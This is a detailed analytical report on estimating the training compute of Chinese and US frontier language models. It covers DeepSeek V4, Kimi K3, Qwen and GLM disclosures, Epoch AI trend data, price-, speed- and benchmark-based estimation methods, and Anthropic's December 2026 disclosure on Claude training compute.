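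As a result, the highest disclosed figure in the table rose by only about a quarter in the 19 months between Qwen2.5-72B and V4-Pro. Pre-training compute also differs a lot among the five developers. Qwen2.5-72B took 2.4 times as much as V3, which came out three months later. An efficiency ratio between "China" and "the US" could therefore change by a factor of two or more depending on which Chinese model the analyst picks.

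The developers round the figures in the disclosed rows, which matters little for most models. DeepSeek gives V4-Flash's active parameters as 13 billion, so the true number could be about 4% higher or lower. For V4-Pro, the rounding error is closer to 1% on the parameters and 1.5% on the tokens.

Errors that small matter for V4-Pro because the simple calculation puts it only 3% below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the multi-token prediction module would add roughly 4%, bringing the total about level with the threshold. Including attention and the post-training of more than ten specialist models would raise it further, so V4-Pro has probably crossed the threshold.

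Accidents during training add compute that token counts don't include. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, both V4 models had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error. DeepSeek sometimes returned to an earlier saved state and repeated the work done since. It later found it could prevent many of the spikes by choosing each token's experts with a slightly older copy of the parameters. This made training about 20% slower while it was switched on, but DeepSeek used it only after a spike and describes the total overhead as negligible. Moonshot pre-trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, according to its technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025). For both companies, the disclosed token total is probably close to what the chips processed in the final run.

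### DeepSeek no longer publishes its chip time

DeepSeek has the best disclosure record of the five, but it published less about V4 than about V3, for which it disclosed the chip type and GPU hours. The infrastructure and pre-training sections of *DeepSeek-V4* describe the model in just as much detail, including the number of layers and experts, the learning rates, the batch sizes and the stages in which DeepSeek lengthened the training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million. But they don't give the GPU hours, the number of GPUs or the type of chip used for training.

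Press accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors. Tom's Hardware went further, writing that DeepSeek avoided the restricted NVIDIA supply chain entirely by training V4 on Ascend. According to Quartz (2026), Huawei acknowledged that its processors were used in the training, but outsiders don't know how DeepSeek divided the work between Huawei and NVIDIA chips.

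*DeepSeek-V4* offers much weaker evidence for training on Huawei chips. DeepSeek writes that it validated one component, a scheme for overlapping communication with calculation, on both NVIDIA chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. The speed-ups it reports for that component are for running the model, including generating answers during reinforcement learning, and not for pre-training. The component's public version is written for NVIDIA chips. None of this rules out training on Ascend chips, but it doesn't support the claim that DeepSeek trained V4 only on them.

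The choice of chip doesn't affect the 6ND estimate, since V4-Pro needed the same number of operations on any hardware. With V3, outsiders could also divide the operations by the GPU hours and check that the implied speed was realistic. For V4, they can only check whether the run was feasible. At V3's speed, V4-Pro's pre-training would take about 7.9 million H800 hours, or 160 days on the 2,048 chips that trained V3. DeepSeek had 16 months between the two releases, so the disclosed token count is believable even if its cluster hadn't grown at all. This check is weak, though, because a figure twice as high would also have been believable with a slightly larger cluster.

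### Kimi K3's active parameters

*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, reports that the model has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. K3 has more than three times as many active parameters as K2 and twice as many as V4-Pro. It is the largest mixture-of-experts model in the table by both total and active parameters.

Moonshot published K3's total parameter count before its active count. Its mid-July 2026 announcement on its product site, Kimi (2026), gave the total of 2.8 trillion and the number of experts the model uses for each token, 16 of 896. The active count followed in the technical report on 27 July. Before then, an outsider might have multiplied 2.8 trillion by 16/896 and estimated about 50 billion active parameters, less than half the correct number.

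The shortcut fails because it treats the whole model as if it consisted of routed experts. Codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3 compresses each token's list of 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before sending it to the routed experts, which keeps them small. Two shared experts still process the full list. The dimensions in the *Kimi K3* model card imply 33 million parameters per routed expert, so 16 of them in each of 92 layers make 49 billion. The other 55 billion or so must be in the parts that process every token, such as the shared experts and attention (both totals are inferred).

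Rots's *Kimi K3* (2026), a software project that rebuilds the design from Moonshot's description, arrives at 104.1 billion active parameters, which supports the published count of 104.2 billion. The match isn't entirely independent, because Rots had to choose nine settings that the report's summary of the architecture leaves open. But Moonshot has released the weights, so an error large enough to affect the compute estimate would be hard to hide.

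### Three scenarios for Kimi K3's tokens

Moonshot did not disclose K3's training token total, its GPU hours, or the number and type of chips used, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese-language guide to the model's pre-training. This is a secondary account, but it is consistent with the launch post and the abstract of the technical report, neither of which gives a token total. Moonshot had disclosed more about K2 a year earlier, publishing the token total and saying that it had trained on H800s, though it gave no GPU hours.

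Each trillion tokens adds 6.25 × 10²³ FLOP to K3's pre-training compute. The table gives three possible totals. The last column shows how long each run would take on 5,000 H800s at 35% utilisation, which is V3's utilisation by the simple count.

| Tokens assumed | Reason for choosing it | Compute (FLOP) | Days on 5,000 H800s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Same as K2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 65 |
| 33 trillion | Same as V4-Pro | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 138 |
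| 50 trillion | Same ratio of tokens to active parameters as K2 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 209 |

The lowest scenario is possible but unlikely. In the table of models above, every developer that published its token counts used at least as many tokens for a new base model as for the one before, and most used many more. Moonshot also had more data by then. By January 2026 it had trained K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images on top of K2's original 15.5 trillion, for a total of some 30 trillion. The middle scenario is therefore the most natural guess, though K3 could share much of its data with K2.5 or almost none.

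Hardware sets only a loose upper limit, because Moonshot hasn't published its chip count either. The Wallstreetcn guide supposes that Moonshot's resources resemble DeepSeek's, with thousands of chips equivalent to NVIDIA's Hopper generation (which includes the H800) but no large installation of newer systems. This is the writer's judgement, not a disclosure. With 3,000 such chips, the 50-trillion scenario would take almost a year, about as long as the interval between K2 and K3. With 10,000, it would take three and a half months.

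Moonshot says K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, but this doesn't help with the estimate because the same gain could apply to a run of any length.

The corrections to 6ND are smaller for K3 than for V3, at least early in training, because K3 uses ordinary attention in only 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens instead of processing each one again. Moonshot began training on texts of 8,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages to a million, according to Rots's *Kimi K3*. If the attention heads are about the same size as V3's, attention adds only around 3% at 8,000 tokens (inferred). But at a million tokens, attention in the 24 ordinary layers alone would need nearly four times as much compute as all the parameters. A long final stage could therefore add noticeably to the total, and its length is also unknown.

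K3's pre-training compute is known only to within about a factor of three. The model very probably exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, since any token total above 16 trillion would put it over. The range is much less useful for comparing efficiency. If a US model with the same capability had used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, K3 would be anywhere from 2 to 6 times as compute-efficient.

### Alibaba's Max models

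Alibaba has long disclosed more about its open models than its closed ones. It published the size and training token count of Qwen-72B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B, which anyone can download. For its strongest models, which carry the name Max, it has given only partial information. It said it used more than 20 trillion tokens to train Qwen2.5-Max, released in January 2025, but didn't give the model's size. For Qwen3-Max, it gave 36 trillion tokens and a total of more than a trillion parameters.

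Qwen3-Max's training token count is public but its active parameter count isn't, the reverse of K3. The other models in the table with at least a trillion parameters use 3.1% to 3.7% of them for each token. If Qwen3-Max did the same, it would have 31 to 37 billion active parameters and a training compute of 7 to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Alibaba's Qwen3-235B uses 9.4%, and at that rate Qwen3-Max would reach 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It would cross the EU threshold at about 46 billion active parameters, which is fewer than either V4-Pro or K3 has.

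A model's total parameter count gives only a rough idea of its training compute. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed a newer model, Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion total parameters according to Wallstreetcn. The same two percentages would give it between 74 and 226 billion active parameters. Even if Alibaba used exactly 36 trillion tokens again, its training compute could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

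*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tries to estimate the size of closed models by asking them about increasingly obscure facts. The idea is that a model can't work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning, so the number it answers correctly should reflect how many parameters it has for storing facts. Open-weight Chinese models can be used to check the method, since their true sizes are public.

| Model | Actual total parameters | Estimate from factual recall |
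|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.0 trillion | 0.68 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 (reasoning mode) | 1.0 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| Kimi K2.6 (reasoning mode) | 1.0 trillion | 0.91 trillion |
| Kimi K2.7-code | 1.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 1.5 trillion |

The estimates for the Kimi models are within a factor of 1.5 of the true values, but the estimate for V4-Flash is more than five times too high. V4-Flash was trained on twice as many tokens as K2, and DeepSeek says it improved its data, so the model may hold more facts per parameter. Whatever the reason, the error would be serious in an efficiency comparison, because a developer that fits more knowledge into a small model would appear to have trained a large one. This would hide the efficiency the analyst is trying to measure. Another limitation is that the method estimates total rather than active parameters.

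### Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu has published parameter and training token counts for its recent base models. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 23 trillion tokens. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The increases in active parameters and training data together raised training compute by about 55%.

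MiniMax was similarly open until mid-2025. Its reports on MiniMax-01 and M1 contain enough detail for the estimates in the table, and it also disclosed the hardware used for M1's reinforcement learning. For M2, released in October 2025, it announced 230 billion total and 10 billion active parameters but no token total. The range in the table assumes between 15 and 36 trillion tokens, and even at the top of that range M2 would have taken less pre-training compute than V3. Because M2 has so few active parameters, its estimate is less uncertain than K3's in absolute terms. K3's range is about 15 times as wide, although the ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate is similar for both models.

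Both companies also report how much they spend on compute, which the other three developers don't. Epoch AI compared this spending with the training compute of the two companies' models. A final training run can't cost more than the company spent, so these figures can rule out an estimate that is far too high, but they can't confirm one because the spending also covers experiments and much else.

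### Models that share a base

Developers release new versions far more often than they pre-train new models. Moonshot followed K2 with K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-code, all with a trillion parameters. DeepSeek built R1, V3.1 and V3.2 on V3 and kept its size. An analyst has to decide how much of the original pre-training compute to count toward each version.

An estimate of the compute needed to reach K2.5's capability should include everything that went into its parameters, including K2's pre-training. An estimate of the compute Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together should include that pre-training only once. Adding up the two rows of the table would count it twice and give 8.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the chips performed only about 5.9 × 10²⁴.

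A new version of a model can take much more compute than the old one even if the two are the same size. Moonshot's K2.5 is the same size as K2 but took about twice as much pre-training compute. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Moonshot trained the model on text and images jointly, mixing in images early and in smaller proportions, whereas developers had usually added them to a finished text model at a late stage. An analyst who assumed that K2.5 took the same compute as K2 would overstate its compute efficiency by a factor of about two.

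The share of new training varies widely between versions:

- R1 used V3's base model as it was, so its extra compute was all post-training.
- V3.1 added about 840 billion tokens, 6% of V3's total. These were long texts, of 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens, for which V3's attention takes more compute than the parameters. If the texts filled the whole length, the extra stage took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or a sixth of V3's pre-training. The 6ND rule would give only a third of that.
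- V3.2 added roughly another 940 billion tokens, mostly to adapt the model to a cheaper kind of attention.
- M1 added 7.5 trillion tokens to MiniMax-01, which raised its pre-training compute by two thirds.

Outsiders often can't tell how the newest versions relate to earlier ones. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026), an article on Moonshot's shortage of computing power, lists Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 753 billion parameters, close to GLM-5's 744 billion. The difference is about the size of one layer, so the two counts may describe the same design with and without an add-on such as a multi-token prediction module. GLM-5.3 was therefore probably developed from GLM-5. But K2.5 shows that two models of equal size can differ twofold in compute, so GLM-5's 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is best treated as a minimum for GLM-5.3.

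The same goes for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 24 October 2026. Huxiu says it has on the order of 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot had similarly called K3 "3T-class". If K3.1 Pro continues K3's training, its total compute is K3's unknown total plus an unknown additional amount.

When Epoch AI calculated how fast training compute was growing, it excluded separately fine-tuned versions of other models to avoid counting the same compute twice. This works well for a model like R1. Continued pre-training on the scale of K2.5's is harder to classify, because excluding K2.5 would omit half the compute used to train it.

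The problem also affects comparisons with spending. Epoch AI matched MiniMax's compute spending from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 with the models the company released in 2025, assuming that firms pay for training some months before a release. Those models include MiniMax-01, M1 and M2. Adding up the compute for each model's full lineage would count MiniMax-01's 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP twice and overstate the final training runs' share of the company's spending.

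### How fast Chinese training compute has grown

Epoch AI has compared the growth of training compute inside and outside China. It classed a model as Chinese if at least one of the organisations behind it was headquartered in China. In each group, it selected the models that ranked among the group's ten largest by training compute when they were released, then kept the language and multimodal models released since 2018. This left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Since late 2021, training compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year for the Chinese models and 4.8 a year for the others.

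At those rates China was falling further behind. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese trend would have needed about two years to reach the level the other trend had reached by the start of 2025. Two years of growth at 2.9 times a year implies a gap of about eightfold (inferred).

The difference between the two rates is less certain than it appears, because the results depend on how Epoch fitted the trends. Epoch fitted straight lines to the logarithm of compute and allowed each line one change of slope.

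| Method | China, growth per year | Elsewhere, growth per year | Annual widening of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models, preferred fit | 2.9 times | 4.8 times | 66% |
| Largest model only | 3.1 times | 4.2 times | 35% |
| Ten largest models, alternative fit | 3.5 times | 4.3 times | 23% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Growth is faster outside China in every version, but the gap widens almost three times as fast in the first version as in the last. With the steeper Chinese trend, catching up to the early-2025 level would take about a year and a half.

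Epoch made a special effort to find Chinese models but warns that its database may still cover them less well, partly because its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese documents. It expects this to matter little for the largest models, which attract attention anywhere. That seems reasonable for open-weight releases, but a large closed model with no published size or token count, like some of the Max series, is easier to miss or misjudge.

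Epoch had no direct compute estimates for 11 important models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it inferred their compute from their benchmark scores. It reports that adding them barely changed the trend's growth rates. But this method assumes a normal relationship between compute and capability, which is what an efficiency ratio is supposed to test. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually efficient, the method would have overestimated its compute. Efficiency comparisons should therefore exclude figures imputed this way.

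The data also end on 7 January 2025, before most of the models in this section's first table were released. Whether the disclosed Chinese models have kept up with the trend since then depends on which model one starts from. From DeepSeek LLM 67B to V4-Pro, DeepSeek's compute grew about 2.8 times a year, almost exactly Epoch's rate. From V3 to V4-Pro, it grew only 2.2 times a year. The shortfall is largest when starting from Qwen2.5-72B. Growth of 2.9 times a year from that model's compute would have reached about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2026, four times V4-Pro's figure.

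Qwen2.5-72B used an unusually large amount of compute for its time, so the last comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown. Developers may also have trained larger models but published too little about them for an estimate. The estimate for K3 is too uncertain to show whether growth has picked up again, because Moonshot's pre-training compute rose between 3 and 10 times in the year from K2 to K3, depending on the token total.

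## Estimating the compute of closed US models

Outsiders know the number of active parameters or training tokens, and often both, for nearly every Chinese model described so far, but they know neither for the leading closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The big laboratories treat training compute as a competitive secret, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

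Compute estimates for closed US models are less certain than those for Chinese models. Kimi K3's pre-training compute is uncertain by about a factor of three, which is a wide range for a Chinese model. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a "speculative" estimate, a grade that allows for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction.

Since analysts can't apply the 6ND rule directly, they estimate compute from what they can observe, such as chip purchases, prices, answering speed and test scores. A few American developers publish their inputs, which analysts can use to check these methods.

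### American models with published inputs

The table applies 6ND to the main American models whose developers published enough for an estimate. As before, the estimates leave out attention and cover only pre-training, except for gpt-oss, whose GPU hours may include post-training.

| Model | Announced | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | June 2024 | 340 billion (dense) | 9 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed |
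| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion (dense) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Apr 2025 | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Apr 2025 | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | Apr 2025 | 288 billion | 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | Disclosed, preliminary |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | 5.1 billion | Not published | 0.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ | Bounded |
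| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | Dec 2025 | 3.2 billion | 25 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Disclosed |
| Trinity Large (Arcee) | Jan 2026 | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |
| Nemotron 3 Super (NVIDIA) | Mar 2026 | 12 billion | 25 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Disclosed |

Llama 3.1 405B is the best reference point. It is a dense model, so all of its parameters are active. Meta also reported that training took 30.84 million H100 hours, which implies that the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. That rate is typical, so the estimate from chip time agrees with the estimate from parameters and training tokens.

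The training compute of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is harder to estimate, even though its weights are public. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100 hours but no token count. At the usual 30% to 50% utilisation, those hours imply 2.2 × 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But with only 5.1 billion active parameters, the model would have to process 73 to 122 trillion tokens to use that much compute, two to three times as many as Llama 4 Scout. Utilisation was probably lower, perhaps because OpenAI spent part of the time on reinforcement learning. At 10% utilisation, the same hours imply 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a more plausible 24 trillion tokens.

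These anchors are poorly suited to judging the leading American models. Those released since Llama 3.1 all took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP or less to train, and none of them led the American field. The only larger anchor since then is Behemoth, and Epoch AI marked its figure as preliminary because Meta was still training the model. Developers of closed American models very rarely publish a total, though the start-up Inflection reported 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2 in 2023.

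### Cluster size and training time

The most direct way to estimate a closed model's training compute is to work out how many chips the developer used and for how long, which gives the GPU hours for the chip-time calculation. The number of chips may come from a leak, a public claim by the company or satellite images of a data centre. Training usually has to fit between when the cluster was ready and when the model was released.

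According to leaked, second-hand accounts, GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 NVIDIA A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. If all the chips ran at a third of that peak for 95 days, the total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also Epoch's figure.

The range is wider for GPT-4.5, for which there is no such leak. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days (both 10th to 90th percentile ranges). It used these figures to estimate the cost of the run, and said it had better evidence for them than for the FLOP. The two low ends at 30% utilisation give 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the two high ends at 50% give 7 × 10²⁶. The inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle, around 2.5 × 10²⁶ (inferred). Training in 8-bit could double any of these figures.

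xAI is easier to follow, because Musk likes to publicise his clusters. The database *Compute-intensive models* bases its Grok-3 entry of 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the training time of 100,000 H100s. That total would keep such a cluster busy for about 136 days at 40% of the 16-bit peak. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, and xAI had started up the cluster the previous summer, so the figure is feasible. It would still be too high if xAI had used some of the chips for something else during those months, which outsiders can't check.

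Dividing a model's training cost by the hourly price of a GPU gives an estimate of the GPU hours used. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $40 million at $4 per H100 hour, training took 10 million hours, or 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% of the chips' 16-bit peak. If it means $60 million at $2 an hour, with the chips at 40% of their 8-bit peak, the estimate is 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eight times as much. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about which Anthropic made a similar remark.

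### Active parameters from price and speed

An analyst can estimate the size of a closed model from its price. Processing each input token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so the developer's cost per input token should rise in proportion to the number of active parameters. The analyst starts with the advertised price per input token, subtracts an assumed profit margin, converts the remaining dollars into chip time and the chip time into operations, and divides by 2 to get the number of active parameters.

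Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.8. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of frontier models on the forum LessWrong, guessed that the model had 650 billion active parameters and ran on Amazon's Trainium 2 chips. If so, processing a million input tokens would take 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or just under half an hour on one chip at 60% utilisation. At $1.23 per chip-hour, that would cost about 57 cents, leaving a margin of 89% on input tokens.

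Estimating a model's size from its price is difficult because the result depends heavily on the assumed margin. For the same price, an 80% margin on input would imply 1.1 trillion active parameters, while a 95% margin would imply under 300 billion. Developers often increase the training text in proportion to a model's size. When they do, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a fourfold uncertainty about size becomes a sixteenfold uncertainty about training compute.

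Answering speed is another clue to a model's size, because chips take longer to fetch a larger model's parameters for each token. But speed also depends on how many customers share each pass through the model, how many chips work together and whether the model drafts several tokens at once. Drafting can make a model of the same size answer about three times as fast. When many customers share a pass, their tokens together use most of the experts, so speed reflects total parameters as well as active ones.

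Price and speed can be ambiguous clues to a model's size. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1 and $5 for Opus 4.5, which also answered faster. These differences suggest that Opus 4.5 is a much smaller model, but Nesov thought it might well be the same size and that Anthropic had lacked suitable chips for Opus 4.1. Both explanations fit the price and speed, but they lead to very different estimates of training compute.

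### Total parameters from serving hardware

Memory sets a rough ceiling on a model's total parameters. Developers prefer to fit a model inside one group of tightly linked chips, because moving data between groups slows down every answer. They also need room for the records of customers' conversations, which together might take half the memory. A group of 64 Trainium 2 chips has about 6 terabytes of memory, so it could comfortably hold 3 trillion parameters at 8 bits each. A rack of NVIDIA's newer GB300 chips has about 21 terabytes and could hold 10 trillion.

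Estimating training compute from the parameter count takes two more guesses, the share of parameters that are active and the number of training tokens. Suppose a model with 3 trillion parameters fills the Trainium group's memory, and its developer trained it on 60 tokens per active parameter. If one parameter in eight is active, as people often assume for American models, the training compute is 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the share is 3.2%, as in Kimi K2, it is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 15 times less. The developer may also not have filled the available memory.

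Analysts sometimes use Chinese models as stand-ins for closed US models because they can inspect the Chinese ones. In a study of demand for AI chips, Epoch AI used the settings of Kimi K2.6 to model how frontier models run, noting that little is known about how closed models differ from it. This is a reasonable way to estimate chip demand, but it would be a poor basis for comparing efficiency, because the US model's assumed design would come from the Chinese model.

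### Benchmark scores, and why they are circular here

When even the hardware is obscure, Epoch AI has estimated compute from test results:

1. It collects benchmark scores for the target model and for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that relates score to compute. It uses only models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family, since the closed models of 2024 were probably more efficient than that.
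3. It reads off the compute at which the curve reaches the target model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

Epoch tested the method by hiding the known compute of some models and estimating it from their scores. The typical error was a factor of 2.2, and the 90% range ran from 1.1 to 5.0.

| Model | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores | Estimate ÷ true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
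| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2-72B | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

A factor of 2.2 is respectable for a rough estimate of compute, but Epoch's method is useless for measuring efficiency. DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored like a typical model with 4.6 times its compute. If DeepSeek had kept its inputs secret, the method would have assigned the model 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its efficiency would have looked average.

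The same would happen to any unusually efficient American model, because dividing its capability by an estimate of this kind only reproduces the curve used to make the estimate. Epoch AI tells users of its database to exclude such estimates from any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

Estimates based on benchmark scores can also be too low. Epoch used benchmark scores to estimate 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Later evidence about OpenAI's cluster points to at least 9 × 10²⁵ and more likely two or three times that, so GPT-4.5 probably got less out of its compute than the curve predicts. Grok 4 seems to have done so too, which means an estimate from its scores would also be too low. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus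 4.

Epoch didn't apply the method to reasoning models such as o1, because the extra compute they use when answering also raises their scores. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came later than the models on the curve, so algorithmic progress would have made the method overestimate its training compute.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The figures in the next table come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. All the figures are inferred, and only the two for Grok models have Epoch's highest confidence label.

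| Model | Epoch's estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Hardware and duration |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmarks and hardware |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmarks |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmarks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmarks |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Training cost |
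| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmarks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | Comparison with earlier models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with earlier models |
| Grok-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Hardware, duration and xAI's statements |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Hardware, duration and xAI's statements |

The labels are only a rough guide. The same GPT-4 estimate is labeled "low-precision" in this list and "speculative" in Epoch's documentation. Epoch gave no specific estimate for GPT-4.1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and said only that each probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Excluding the estimates based on benchmarks removes most of the best-known models of 2024 from any efficiency comparison.

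The Opus 4 figure rests on a series of guesses. Epoch started with a range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assumed that Anthropic had scaled up from there, and arrived at 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ for Opus 4. The published number is near the top of that range.

Epoch has published less about later models. Its research summary gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 and calls it the largest known training run. For GPT-5, Epoch estimated only that training compute was lower than for GPT-4.5. Epoch's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because new reasoning methods gave more improvement per FLOP and the company was in a hurry.

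That argument matters for anyone who estimates the compute of closed models by extending a trend. OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, which would have put GPT-5 at 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5, that estimate is at least three times too high, even if GPT-4.5 was at the top of its estimated range. Epoch also noted that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 had used less than about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. The largest training runs were mostly for models that were not state of the art.

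### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of training compute, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic partly disclosed its own figures in Kaplan's article and in posts by Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders. Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Many took "considerably less", according to the wording quoted by backslashN. IT之家 reports that McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude. He also reportedly confirmed in a follow-up post that the 10²⁶ figure includes reinforcement learning.

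Anthropic had made a similar correction in March 2025, when it told a writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger. The company added that future models would be much bigger. Some may be, but most of the 2026 models evidently stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point in California's frontier AI law, SB 53. It now considers that threshold too high to cover every capable model, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. He acknowledged that Anthropic can't see their training data, so its belief is an outsider's estimate.

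### How one outside estimate changed

Nesov combined most of the methods above to estimate that the initial training of Opus 4 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit precision, and thought that several later 4.x versions might share that base model.

Nesov's estimate starts from Anthropic's announcement in December 2024 that a new group of data centres would have five times the computing power behind its leading models at the time. Nesov took this to mean about 400,000 Trainium 2 chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, and divided by five to get the equivalent of 50,000 H100s for the existing models. Running that many H100s for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak gives 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

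Nesov estimated the model's size from its compute. Meta's experiments for Llama 3.1 suggested that a dense model makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute when trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. Other research suggested three times as many for a mixture-of-experts model with one parameter in eight active, so Nesov used 120 tokens per active parameter. The rule C = 6ND then becomes C = 720N², and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives 650 billion active parameters.

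Finally, Nesov calculated that a model of that size would earn an overall margin of 83% to 84% at Anthropic's prices for Opus 4.8, after allowing for cached text and the higher cost of writing tokens. The size estimate therefore seemed consistent with industry analysts' earlier claim of a margin above 80%.

Anthropic's statement suggested that the compute figure was several times too high. Replying to backslashN, Nesov first tried cutting it by a factor of four, which halves the number of active parameters. A model that small would cost so little to run that the margin would come out too high, unless the chips ran at only about 30% utilisation. Nesov preferred to spread the correction over several assumptions.

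| | Before the disclosure | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens (calculated) | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Utilisation when answering customers | 60% to 70% | About 40% |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²⁶ | About 7.5 × 10²⁵ |

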